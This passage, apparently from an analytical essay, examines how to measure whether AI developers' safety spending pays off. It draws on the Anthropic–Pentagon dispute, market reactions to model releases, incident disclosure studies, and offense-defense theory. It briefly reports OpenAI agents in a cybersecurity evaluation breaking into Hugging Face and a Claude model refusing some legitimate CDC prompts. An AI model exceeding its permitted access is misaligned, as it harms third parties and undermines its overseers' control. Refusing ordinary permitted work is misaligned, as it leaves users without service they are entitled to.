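The method works for sales too. If an app had 100,000 downloads a day and that number was growing by 2 percent a day, it would have reached about 122,000 a day ten days later without any event. If it reached 200,000 instead, the event added about 78,000 downloads that day, not the full increase of 100,000.

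### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known test of whether customers reward a developer's caution. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

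| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| February 24 | Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gives Anthropic three days to accept; the company publishes its looser safety policy the same day |
| February 26 | Dario Amodei refuses publicly |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company; OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal within hours |
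| March 4 | The Pentagon formally notifies Anthropic that it is a "supply chain risk" |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| March 26 | Lin suspends the measures |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces that it will deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity |
| April 8 | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under a different law |
| August 27 | Lin rules that the government illegally retaliated against Anthropic |
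| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Even defining the event and its window would be hard in an event study. If the event is Amodei's refusal on February 26, a window of one day on either side includes the government's punishment and OpenAI's deal, while a window that ends before the punishment covers less than a day. The refusal also came two days after Anthropic had loosened its general safety policy, so customers who paid attention that week may not have concluded that the company was becoming more careful.

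### Downloads, uninstalls and revenue

Consumers reacted quickly. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store, and uninstalls of ChatGPT increased by 295 percent in a day.

Neither figure shows how many customers Anthropic gained. An increase of 295 percent means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before. If 0.1 percent of users normally uninstall the app each day, about 0.4 percent did so that day. An App Store ranking shows only that Claude had more recent downloads than other apps, and most people who download a chatbot never pay for it. Some people who deleted ChatGPT may have been angry at OpenAI's deal without caring much about Anthropic's restrictions. In that case, Anthropic would have gained less if OpenAI had stayed out of the dispute.

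Publicity is another confounder. The president attacked Anthropic by name, and many people who had never tried Claude must have heard of it that weekend. A company that became equally famous for some other reason might also have climbed the rankings. To isolate the effect of publicity, a researcher could check whether the new users stayed longer or paid more often than people who joined after other bursts of publicity.

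Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in April, and its revenue grew by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters. But it also announced Mythos in April and released Claude Fable 5 in June, and both could have attracted customers regardless of what happened at the Pentagon.

The dispute's effect on revenue depends on how fast Anthropic would have grown without it. Revenue in the second quarter was about $11.4 billion. If it would otherwise have grown by 30 percent, to $14.9 billion, the dispute added about $1.9 billion to the third quarter, but if it would have grown by 60 percent, to $18.3 billion, the dispute cost about $1.5 billion. Both growth rates are invented, but a company growing this fast has no obvious normal rate to use instead.

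### The sworn estimate of losses

Anthropic's executives described the losses in statements to the court in March, which a Reuters report in The Standard summarizes.

| Executive | Business affected | Status in March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krishna Rao, finance chief | "Multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue | Forecast of what the government's actions could cost |
| Krishna Rao | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from work for the Pentagon | At risk |
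| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | More than $150 million a year from current and expected Pentagon contracts | Loss expected immediately |
| Paul Smith, commercial chief | More than $100 million expected through a partner's project for the US Food and Drug Administration | Partner had switched to a rival's model |
| Paul Smith | About $180 million in negotiations with financial institutions | Disrupted |
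| Paul Smith | A $15 million contract | Paused |
| Paul Smith | A $10 million contract with a financial technology company | Cut to $5 million |

Smith's examples add up to about $300 million, and most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win. The only stated cut to an existing contract was $5 million. The rest of Rao's "multiple billions" was a forecast of how other customers would behave.

Rao adjusted the forecast for how likely customers were to give the government's order a "maximal reading", meaning they would cut all ties with Anthropic to be safe. The result depends heavily on that guess. If customers who do some military work bring in $8 billion a year, for example, losing 5 percent of that revenue would cost Anthropic $400 million, and losing half would cost it $4 billion. The company's lawyer gave a similarly wide range, from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according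 to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

The estimate also came from a litigant seeking an emergency order, which large, irreversible losses would help it get. Anthropic's executives were under oath, which is a reason to believe the deals they described, but they had no reason to mention customers who came to Anthropic because of its stand, so the figures cover only losses. When the appeals court denied Anthropic's request in April, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", but it was comparing that risk with the risks to national security during a war and gave no figure of its own.

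Actual revenue can't settle whether Rao was right, because the forecast assumed that the government's measures would stay in force, and Lin suspended the broadest of them after four weeks. If Anthropic has a good year, Rao may have greatly overestimated the losses, or the court may have prevented losses that would otherwise have occurred.

### What did Anthropic pay for?

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms can't be used to estimate ∂W/∂s, the payoff from another dollar of safety spending, because keeping the restrictions on military use in the contract took almost no money, staff or computing power. Lin found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models.

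The restrictions might still count as a safety measure. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and keeping an unreliable model out of weapons would prevent harm. But this would mostly protect people other than the customer, the Pentagon, which wanted the restrictions removed.

The courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. She noted that the Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the restrictions were in place. On March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator still told Amodei that they were "very close". If Lin is right, a developer that refused the same terms quietly might have lost only the Pentagon's own business.

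The appeals court saw it differently, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Two of the three judges thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. By that reasoning, even a quiet refusal could have led to the designation. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

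The losses have at least two causes, refusing a customer's terms and angering a government that can frighten other customers. The financial technology company that halved its contract blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon, and it may have had no opinion about autonomous weapons. A safety measure that the government ignored, such as extra testing before a release, would not put off such a customer.

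Anthropic's own records could partly separate the effect of the ban from the effects of publicity and new models. The ban on contractors directly threatened customers that do military work. Other customers saw the same publicity and could buy the same new models. If spending by the two groups had been growing at the same rate before February 27, the difference in growth afterward would be a reasonable estimate of what the ban cost Anthropic. It would not measure what Anthropic gained or lost from the refusal itself.

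A smaller episode in the court record comes closer to testing ordinary safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The safeguards inconvenienced a customer, but Anthropic apparently kept its business.

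### Investors and two Chinese models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded during the dispute, so there were analysts' opinions but no share prices to study. The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) in March that businesses were putting "pencils down" on Claude projects and called the situation a nightmare for Anthropic. The Ramp figures for April show little sign of serious harm, but they would still count a customer that paused a large project and kept a small subscription.

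Market reactions to AI news can be observed for listed companies, but they are hard to interpret. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both performed nearly as well as the best American models of their time. R1 was also far cheaper, which led investors to question how many chips AI companies would need. Kimi K3 was priced closer to its American rivals.

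The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5 percent both times. In January 2025 the losses were concentrated among companies that supply computing power, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17.0 percent. In July 2026 Nvidia fell by only 4.6 percent, while two Chinese developers that sell little besides AI models, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35.1 and 17.1 percent. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other businesses, lost less than 2 percent.

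The measured effect of DeepSeek's R1 release depended heavily on the choice of event window. DeepSeek released the model on January 20, but share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after people had seen how widely it was used and read outside analyses. A window of one day on either side of the release would have missed Nvidia's 17 percent fall. Investors might be just as slow to react to a safety failure if they had to wait for an outside investigator to explain it.

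Taboga reported plain price changes, with no adjustment for what would have happened anyway, and described them as "not estimates of causal effects". Subtracting the changes in two indexes from Nvidia's shows how much the adjustment can matter:

| Change in Nvidia's share price | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Minus the change in the S&P 500 | −15.5 points | −3.1 points |
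| Minus the change in a semiconductor index | −7.9 points | +1.2 points |

In July 2026 Nvidia's shares did worse than the market but better than those of other chip companies. Comparing Nvidia with other chip companies removes the effect of a general fall in chip shares that was already under way that month. It would also remove any damage that Kimi K3 did to all of them, so neither comparison is clearly right.

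Other news affected both windows. Companies were reporting earnings during each one, and in July the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga pointed out that good news might have hidden part of a loss, just as bad news might have exaggerated it, so the price changes can't even serve as upper limits on the loss.

The July data also includes prices for futures contracts tied to the value of the private developers. Some cryptocurrency exchanges sell these contracts before a company lists its shares. In the Kimi K3 window, the contract for OpenAI fell by 5.0 percent and the one for Anthropic by 1.8 percent. Taboga warned against comparing these contracts directly with shares because the contracts may have few traders, and those traders may not resemble ordinary investors.

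A researcher could still use these contracts to study a safety failure from the same month, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In some ways the break-in suits an event study better than the Pentagon dispute, because it was unplanned and involved one developer's models. The researcher could compare OpenAI's contract with Anthropic's from the moment the news became public. But the two contracts moved 3.2 points apart in the three days around Kimi K3's release, so a gap of that size after the break-in would not be convincing evidence that investors cared about it. Microsoft's shares are an even weaker guide, because its stake in OpenAI is a small part of a very large business.

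A stock market listing makes better studies possible, but the usual method needs about a year of earlier share prices to estimate α and β. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, so until its shares have traded for that long, a researcher would have to borrow those values from similar companies. The price at which a company first sells its shares is even less informative about safety, because it is a single number that reflects growth, profits, lawsuits and everything else investors know.

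### Do share prices reflect AI risks?

Researchers can also look for a long-run pattern in many companies' returns. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) asked whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks earn higher returns on average. If a risk affects much of the economy, investors can't avoid it by owning many different companies, so they may demand a higher return on the shares most exposed to it.

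Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025, used software to find recurring topics in them, and matched the topics to seven risk categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Shen then measured how closely each company's shares followed the daily amount of news in a category.

Only news in the misinformation category had a reliable effect. After standard adjustments, the companies whose shares rose most with this news returned about half a percent a month, or 6 to 7 percent a year, more than those whose shares rose least. But the category's name is misleading. Shen read the articles behind its largest peaks and found that most were about government policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets the effect as investors responding to how clear AI policy was.

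Shen did not test the category closest to most frontier safety work, failures and limitations of AI systems, because none of the topics matched it well enough to produce a usable measure. The study is therefore not evidence that investors ignore such failures. Even a test that found no effect would not rule out large losses at individual companies. Investors who own many companies can mostly avoid the damage from an accident at one developer, so they need no extra return for that risk, but the developer's own shareholders could still lose heavily.

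*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 percent after AI incidents at five American financial companies. That is a large loss, but with only five companies, a single one could account for most of it. If one had lost 80 percent for some other reason, the remaining four would have lost only about 6 percent on average. These companies also used AI in their business, which is different from developing frontier models.

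### Incidents that companies don't mention

Share prices can respond to a risk only if investors know about it. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used this rule to find out which AI harms companies treat as financial risks. They matched 1,901 incidents between 2016 and 2026 to the filings of the companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. For each incident, they checked whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing.

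| Company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. To check whether this gap arose only because companies write more about system failures in general, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year. By chance alone, 29 percent of the harms to society would have had earlier warnings, but only 1 percent did.

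This fits the distinction between safety for buyers and safety for others. A company whose product fails can lose customers or face a lawsuit, while few individuals can sue over damage to public debate. But Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. A missing warning might mean that the harm cost the company nothing, or that it was expensive and the company kept quiet. At a very large company, a costly incident might also be too small to matter to investors. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, including some that injured workers.

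Counting half of the incidents as disclosed is generous, because a general sentence about inaccurate AI could count as a warning about a specific failure. Only 23 incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer to what had happened. The analysis excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

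Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. A small fall may therefore mean that investors had already paid less for the shares because of that risk. Anthropic's prospectus warns of almost every conceivable AI risk, so later event studies of the company might find small reactions even if investors take safety seriously.

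### Airline crashes, recalls and fines

Economists have had more success measuring these effects in older industries. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) compared airlines' share prices after different kinds of crashes. Prices fell significantly when the airline was at fault but not when something else had caused the crash. Both kinds of crash bring terrible publicity, so the difference suggests that investors were reacting to what the crash revealed about the airline. A general fall after crashes would be much weaker evidence of this.

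The study was possible because crashes have exact times, the airlines had listed shares, and official investigators publish a cause. AI incidents often lack all three. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents, but for 865 of them they had to use the date a database listed the incident under, because the records didn't show when the harm began. No official body routinely determines whether an AI incident was the developer's fault, the customer's or nobody's.

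Product recalls are also well documented, since regulators announce them on a known date and name the product and the maker. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that recalls of drugs and cars cost shareholders far more than the direct expense of the recall. The shares of competing companies fell too, so comparing a developer with its rivals could understate its loss. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant loss. Researchers thus disagreed about much the same cases, even with dozens of dated events and listed companies to study.

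Better records can also change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after a law required owners to report their safety records in financial filings. A similar rule for AI developers would give researchers the dates and counts they need, and might raise the payoff of safety by letting investors compare companies.

Investors' reactions to fines on financial companies suggest which kinds of safety the competitive payoff would cover. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied British companies whose regulators announced nothing before imposing a penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same time. The companies' market value fell by much more than the fine when they had harmed their customers or investors, but not when they had harmed third parties. If AI is similar, investors would punish a developer much more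 for harming its own customers than for harming third parties, unless a court or regulator made it pay for the harm.

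## Testing a measure and judging a claim

A measure of safety's payoff deserves trust only if it predicts something the researcher didn't already know. Scholars have tested offense-defense theory this way because it clearly predicts that wars are more common when attack is easier. Van Evera's historical cases supported this prediction, but several other scholars tested it and found little support or the opposite pattern.

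### How offense-defense theory fared

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested the theory on the international system as a whole. They used event-count models, which estimate how the number of wars or lesser military disputes changes with conditions at the time. Such models usually have a form like

expected number of wars = e^(a + b × balance + c × other conditions)

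where a higher balance favors offense. If b is 0.7, a one-point shift toward offense doubles the expected number of wars. If b is zero, the shift makes no difference. The theory's proponents claimed that shifts in the balance have an important effect and explain conflict better than other theories do. The results cast doubt on the theory and suggested that its competitors explain a good deal.

In *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, Nilsson (2012) analyzed wars from 1817 to 1992 and also got results that contradicted the theory. Nilsson concluded that when offense dominates, arms races and the fear of attack should be less severe than the theorists assumed.

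In Europe, war may even have been more common when defense was stronger. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, looked at the wars themselves instead of classifying weapons. Long wars of attrition suggest a strong defense, and short wars with decisive battles suggest a strong offense. By this standard, defense dominated from 1648 to 1789, when wars were frequent and costly. Offense was stronger from 1815 to 1914, when wars were rarer and less costly.

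Fearon reasoned that a strong offense makes war a bigger gamble. Before the French Revolution, a ruler could fight at the edges of the kingdom with little fear of losing the throne. After Napoleon, a lost war was more likely to bring an enemy army to the capital. Van Evera answered that the logic seems sound, but that there are very few historical examples of policymakers who treated offensive dominance as a reason for caution. Fearon also acknowledged two facts that support the theory, since nuclear weapons and distance both favor defense. The major powers have been at peace with each other since nuclear weapons arrived, and neighbors fight far more often than distant states.

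Van Evera rated most of the nineteenth century as favoring defenders, partly because he counted diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance. Fearon objected that this argument depended almost entirely on diplomacy. Saying that "defensive diplomacy" causes peace comes close to saying that states have fewer wars when they try to avoid them. Both scholars studied much the same wars, and what each included in the balance helped decide whether the theory passed the test.

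The theory's defenders can reasonably reply that Gortzak and colleagues' statistical tests used a balance for the whole system, while Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio applies to a particular pair of states. An invention could make attack easier for one pair and harder for another without changing the system-wide average. If there are several theories about several balances, as Lynn-Jones argued, a failed test of one needn't refute the others. And if Blagden is right that the balance matters only to states that already have a motive for war, a sample that includes many other states would show only a weak effect.

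These replies also make the theory harder to refute. Lynn-Jones reports that at a conference in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued for giving up on the theory because it lacked empirical support. That may be too quick, given how poor the measures are, but defenders can't answer every failed test with a new definition. Researchers who study AI developers can avoid this problem by writing down, before they see any sales data, how they will measure safety and what result would count against the claim that safety pays.

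Stephen Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, kept the idea of a balance but argued that it depends mostly on strategic and tactical choices, such as how an army uses its troops, and less on technology. Biddle tested this version against the orthodox one and found that it performed better. According to Blagden, research of this kind uses concrete outcomes, such as the attacker's casualties per defender lost or per unit of territory taken. A review of Biddle's later book, *Military Power* (2004), describes a slightly weaker claim, that how armies use their forces matters as much as their size and technology.

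Biddle's causes are harder to score than weapons. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, Biddle's survey of earlier approaches classes assessments of tactics, skill, morale and leadership as subjective. Research on AI developers faces the same trade-off, because a budget is easier to record than the quality of the work it paid for. Suppose two developers each spend $10 million on classifiers that block dangerous requests. One tunes them well and gains $20 million of business, while the other blocks so many harmless requests that it loses $20 million. A study that measured the investment only by spending would show no average effect on sales. It would not show that the effect depended on how well the classifiers were tuned, which is what a manager most needs to know.

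### Inferring the advantage from the winner

Fearon's method infers the balance from the results of wars. Fearon quotes Levy's warning that this can be circular. If scholars measure the offensive advantage by how well attackers did, they can use the measure to predict how often wars break out, but not that attackers will succeed, because the measure is based on that success.

The argument about AI is circular when someone infers from Anthropic's growth that the market rewards safety, then uses that conclusion to explain the same growth. To avoid this, a researcher has to estimate the payoff from one set of cases and use the estimate to predict outcomes in another. If contracts from 2025 suggested that banks pay more for models that resist hijacking, the researcher could predict which developers would gain banks as customers in 2026, then check whether they did.

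Fearon also identified the subtler mistake of confusing the offense-defense balance with an attacker's chance of winning. Fearon's definition compares the value of attacking with the value of defending for the same state. A state may win because it is richer or better led, so we can't tell from its victory whether it would have done even better on defense.

Fearon uses the example of Germany's tanks. Many scholars say that tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, but Germany had worked out how to use them before its rivals did. In the 1970s and 1980s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had large tank forces, the conventional view was that defense had the advantage. Tanks may therefore have shifted the balance of power toward Germany in the 1930s without giving attackers in general an advantage.

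Comparing Anthropic with its rivals has the same flaw. The formula for a safety-advantaged situation, ∂W/∂s − ∂W/∂k > 0, compares two ways one developer could spend a dollar. Anthropic could be outgrowing its rivals because it has better programmers, and it might have grown even faster if it had moved money from safety to capability. Its success might also come from adopting a practice before others learned it, in which case the gain would shrink as they caught up.

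Outcomes can also mislead because people respond to danger. Fearon pointed out that if states realize a technology greatly favors attack, they may agree to punish anyone who adopts it, so an offensive advantage could lead to peace. Similarly, developers in a strongly capability-advantaged industry might become alarmed enough to accept common safety rules. An observer who saw them all spending heavily on safety and making good profits could easily conclude, wrongly, that the market had rewarded the spending.

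### What Europe's leaders believed in 1914

Before the First World War, as Jervis and Van Evera argued, Europe's leaders badly overestimated how easily an attack would succeed. A researcher in 1913 who inferred the balance between offense and defense from war plans and arms purchases would have made the same mistake.

The belief was mistaken, but it had some basis. Fearon suggests that leaders expect the next war to look roughly like the last several, and the wars of the previous century tended to be short and decisive. Prussia, for example, defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866. Fearon uses the First World War as a dividing line between periods because it surprised observers so completely. AI executives may likewise rely on the last few model releases to judge how much caution sets them back, and their judgment could become outdated when customers, laws or the technology change.

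Van Evera concluded that the perceived balance has even larger effects than the real one, and that offensive dominance "is more often imagined than real". He also thought that real offensive dominance reinforces itself, because states respond by adopting more offensive doctrines, which make conquest easier still. A belief about AI could become partly true in a similar way. If every developer thinks that a month's delay is ruinous, they will all release models as fast as they can. Customers may then expect a new model every few weeks and leave a developer that takes longer. A researcher who then measured the cost of delay would get the right figure for the current market, but that cost could be much lower if developers expected each other to take more time.

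### What developers' conduct reveals

A developer's conduct is still useful evidence, but only of what the developer believes. Anthropic wrote in its first safety policy, in September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company also reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. When Anthropic removed the pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that a pause by one company would let the developers with the weakest protections take the lead.

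Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause suggests that it expected a unilateral pause to cost it more than the pause was worth, but doesn't show how much more. If the company valued the extra safety from a pause at $4 billion, it would have dropped the promise whether it expected to lose $5 billion or $50 billion. A researcher can infer only a minimum expected loss from the company's conduct, and only if the researcher knows how much the company values safety for its own sake.

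The removal also has other explanations. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning and thought a promise nobody would follow was worse than an honest constraint. Outsiders had already stopped believing the promise. On one prediction market, the estimated chance that Anthropic would ever pause fell from about a third to about 2 percent, dropping at each revision of the policy. Removing a promise that few people believe doesn't require a large change in expected profits.

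The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safeguards against severe harm, says that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It may have included this clause because it expected safeguards to lose it more business once a rival went without them. It could equally have reasoned that safeguards prevent less harm when criminals can use the rival's system. Reserving the option also committed OpenAI to very little, so the clause is weaker evidence than an actual adjustment would be.

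*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is more explicit about which precautions a company can take alone. The essay, from September, proposes that developers slow the pace at which their models become more capable. Anthropic is accepting embedded evaluators on its own, but the other steps require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that he expects a company that slows down alone to lose some. Anthropic said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is", in a passage quoted at third hand by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

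These statements also serve Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was "currently winning that AI race" when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader benefits from a rule that keeps everyone in the same order, so it would have reason to support one even if it cared nothing about safety. But Karpf also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, and the leader's advantage can't explain why its rivals would. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI went further than Amodei in one respect, writing that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers shared safety standards. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes this as a sign of growing agreement, but it would be much better evidence if a developer slowed down before its rivals did.

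Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, its choices reflect its values as well as its expected profits. He also describes a commercial benefit, saying that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He seems to believe that some precautions benefit a company commercially by attracting recruits, but that a unilateral slowdown does not. These beliefs are consistent, but either could be wrong.

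The best way to test whether a developer overestimates how many customers its safeguards will lose is to record its forecasts in advance. Before introducing each safeguard, the developer could write down the loss it expects, then compare that with the result. After ten or twenty safeguards, it would know whether its managers habitually overestimate the loss. Developers probably make such forecasts already for their own planning. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to see these forecasts, although their job is to check safety practices, not sales.

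### Six or eight developers

Researchers might hope to skip all this by giving each frontier developer a safety score and correlating the scores with revenue growth. There are too few developers for that to work well. By the usual standard, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. For n developers, it has to exceed

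t ÷ √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is a cutoff from a standard statistical table.

| Number of developers | t | Correlation needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2.776 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 2.447 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.145 | 0.50 |
| 44 | 2.018 | 0.30 |

Correlations above 0.8 are rare when many things affect the outcome, as with a company's growth. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of six developers would find a significant result only about one time in six. A study that did find one would overstate the correlation, because with six developers only correlations of about 0.81 or higher are significant. Failing to find a significant correlation among six developers is therefore very weak evidence that investing in safety has no competitive benefit.

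A significant result can be just as misleading, because one company may produce it. Here are six invented developers:

| Developer | Safety score | Revenue growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 30% |
| B | 2 | 50% |
| C | 3 | 40% |
| D | 4 | 30% |
| E | 4 | 50% |
| F | 10 | 150% |

Among the first five developers, safety and growth have a correlation of exactly zero. Adding developer F raises it to 0.94, well above the cutoff, so a single unusual company creates what looks like an industry-wide pattern. Anthropic could easily be such an outlier in a real study, so researchers should always repeat the calculation without it.

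Trying many measures makes false results more likely. Five safety scores and four measures of success give 20 possible correlations. Even if safety had no effect, about one of the 20 would be significant by chance. Researchers who report only that one may not realize they have done anything wrong. Because raters disagree so much about developers' safety, some score will usually give the desired answer.

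Following the same developers for longer helps less than it seems to. Eight quarters of data on six developers give 48 observations, but these are far from independent because a company's reputation and culture change slowly.

The sample also leaves out companies that failed. Blagden raises a similar problem with wars, since every war that happened is one that somebody thought worth the risk. If several careful AI companies ran out of money before reaching the frontier, studying only the survivors would overstate how profitable caution was, and it would understate this if careless companies had failed after accidents. A better study would start with every company that tried to build frontier models and record what became of each.

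### When growth pays for safety

Even a strong correlation in a large sample wouldn't show whether safety spending increases revenue or the reverse. Rich companies can afford more of everything, including safety. Suppose a developer always spends 5 percent of its revenue on safety. When its revenue grows from $2 billion to $10 billion, its safety spending rises from $100 million to $500 million. The two are perfectly correlated, even though the spending may have had no effect on revenue.

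Measuring safety spending as a share of the budget would fix this example, since the share stays at 5 percent. The general problem would remain, because a company with plenty of cash may also spend a larger share on work that doesn't bring in money immediately. Investors could have the opposite effect by pressing a fast-growing company to spend less on safety. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic loosened its safety policy in steps, each at a higher valuation.

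If safety spending tends to rise before growth does, growth is less likely to have caused the spending. But a company may hire safety staff because it expects a successful model next year, so the researcher also needs to know what the company expected. A sudden change in safety funding that is unrelated to the company's prospects is more useful. If a safety team got a large private donation, for example, any later change in sales would be easier to attribute to the team's work.

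A developer's safety and commercial success may also share a cause, such as excellent researchers who make its models both safer and more capable. Comparing developers with equally capable models would help to account for this, but it could also hide some of the benefit of safety. If Amodei is right that responsible practices attract talented recruits, better models are one way that safety helps a developer compete, and the comparison would leave that out. A researcher should therefore report the result with and without the adjustment for capability. The difference would roughly indicate how much model quality matters, but not how much of that quality came from recruits attracted by the developer's safety practices.

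### Three better designs

A developer could learn much more by running randomized experiments on its own customers. Chance decides which customers get which version of a product, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. Anthropic loosened its biology and cybersecurity safeguards in 2026 after complaints about false alarms. If it had first made the change for a random half of its business customers, it could have compared the two halves' spending a few months later.

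If 90 percent of customers renew each month and the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, the experiment needs about 14,000 customers in each group. The developer should assign whole businesses to a group, because colleagues would notice if their models behaved differently. It should handle its largest accounts separately, since a few of them could determine the result. It could compare two settings that it already considers safe enough, or two ways of explaining a refusal, but it shouldn't turn off protection against serious misuse for the experiment.

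The result would be a reliable estimate of how one safeguard affects sales to existing customers. It would leave out the safeguard's effect on the developer's reputation, because both groups read the same news, and it would leave out rivals' responses. It also couldn't measure the value of preventing a catastrophe that never happens in either group.

Matching customers is the next best option when researchers can't randomize. They pair each business that experienced a change in safeguards with one that didn't but is similar in size, industry and past AI use. Suppose that after the change, spending grew by 12 percent among the affected businesses and 9 percent among their matches. If the affected businesses had been growing one percentage point faster before the change, it added about two points rather than three.

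Unlike the experiment, this design can compare customers of different developers, so it can detect businesses that switch. Its weakness is that similar businesses may differ in ways no record shows. A hospital that chose the more cautious provider may have a more cautious director, who would have bought AI slowly whatever the provider did. Ramp has suitable data because it sees payments to many providers, but it would need to add information about what each customer uses the models for. Developers have that information only for their own customers.

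Laws can create a comparison by treating similar companies differently. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer with $510 million in revenue should otherwise be much like one with $490 million. If many developers were near the threshold, comparing those just above it with those just below would give a good estimate of how much the requirements helped or hurt their growth.

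In practice, very few companies are likely to be near the limit. Anthropic made about $17 billion in one quarter, and a company just under the limit could delay a contract to stay there. California has also had similar requirements since January 2026, so New York's law will change less than it would have alone. Illinois may offer a cleaner change to study, because its law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Researchers could compare customers' behavior before and after the first audits. But the requirement will apply to all the largest developers at once, so the comparison would measure the effect of a precaution they all take, not what one developer gains or loses by taking it first.

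| Design | What it would estimate | What it would miss | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random safeguard settings | Effect of one safeguard on current customers' spending | Reputation, rivals' responses, catastrophes | The developer |
| Matched customers | Effect of a change on spending and switching | Hidden differences between customers | Payment companies such as Ramp; developers |
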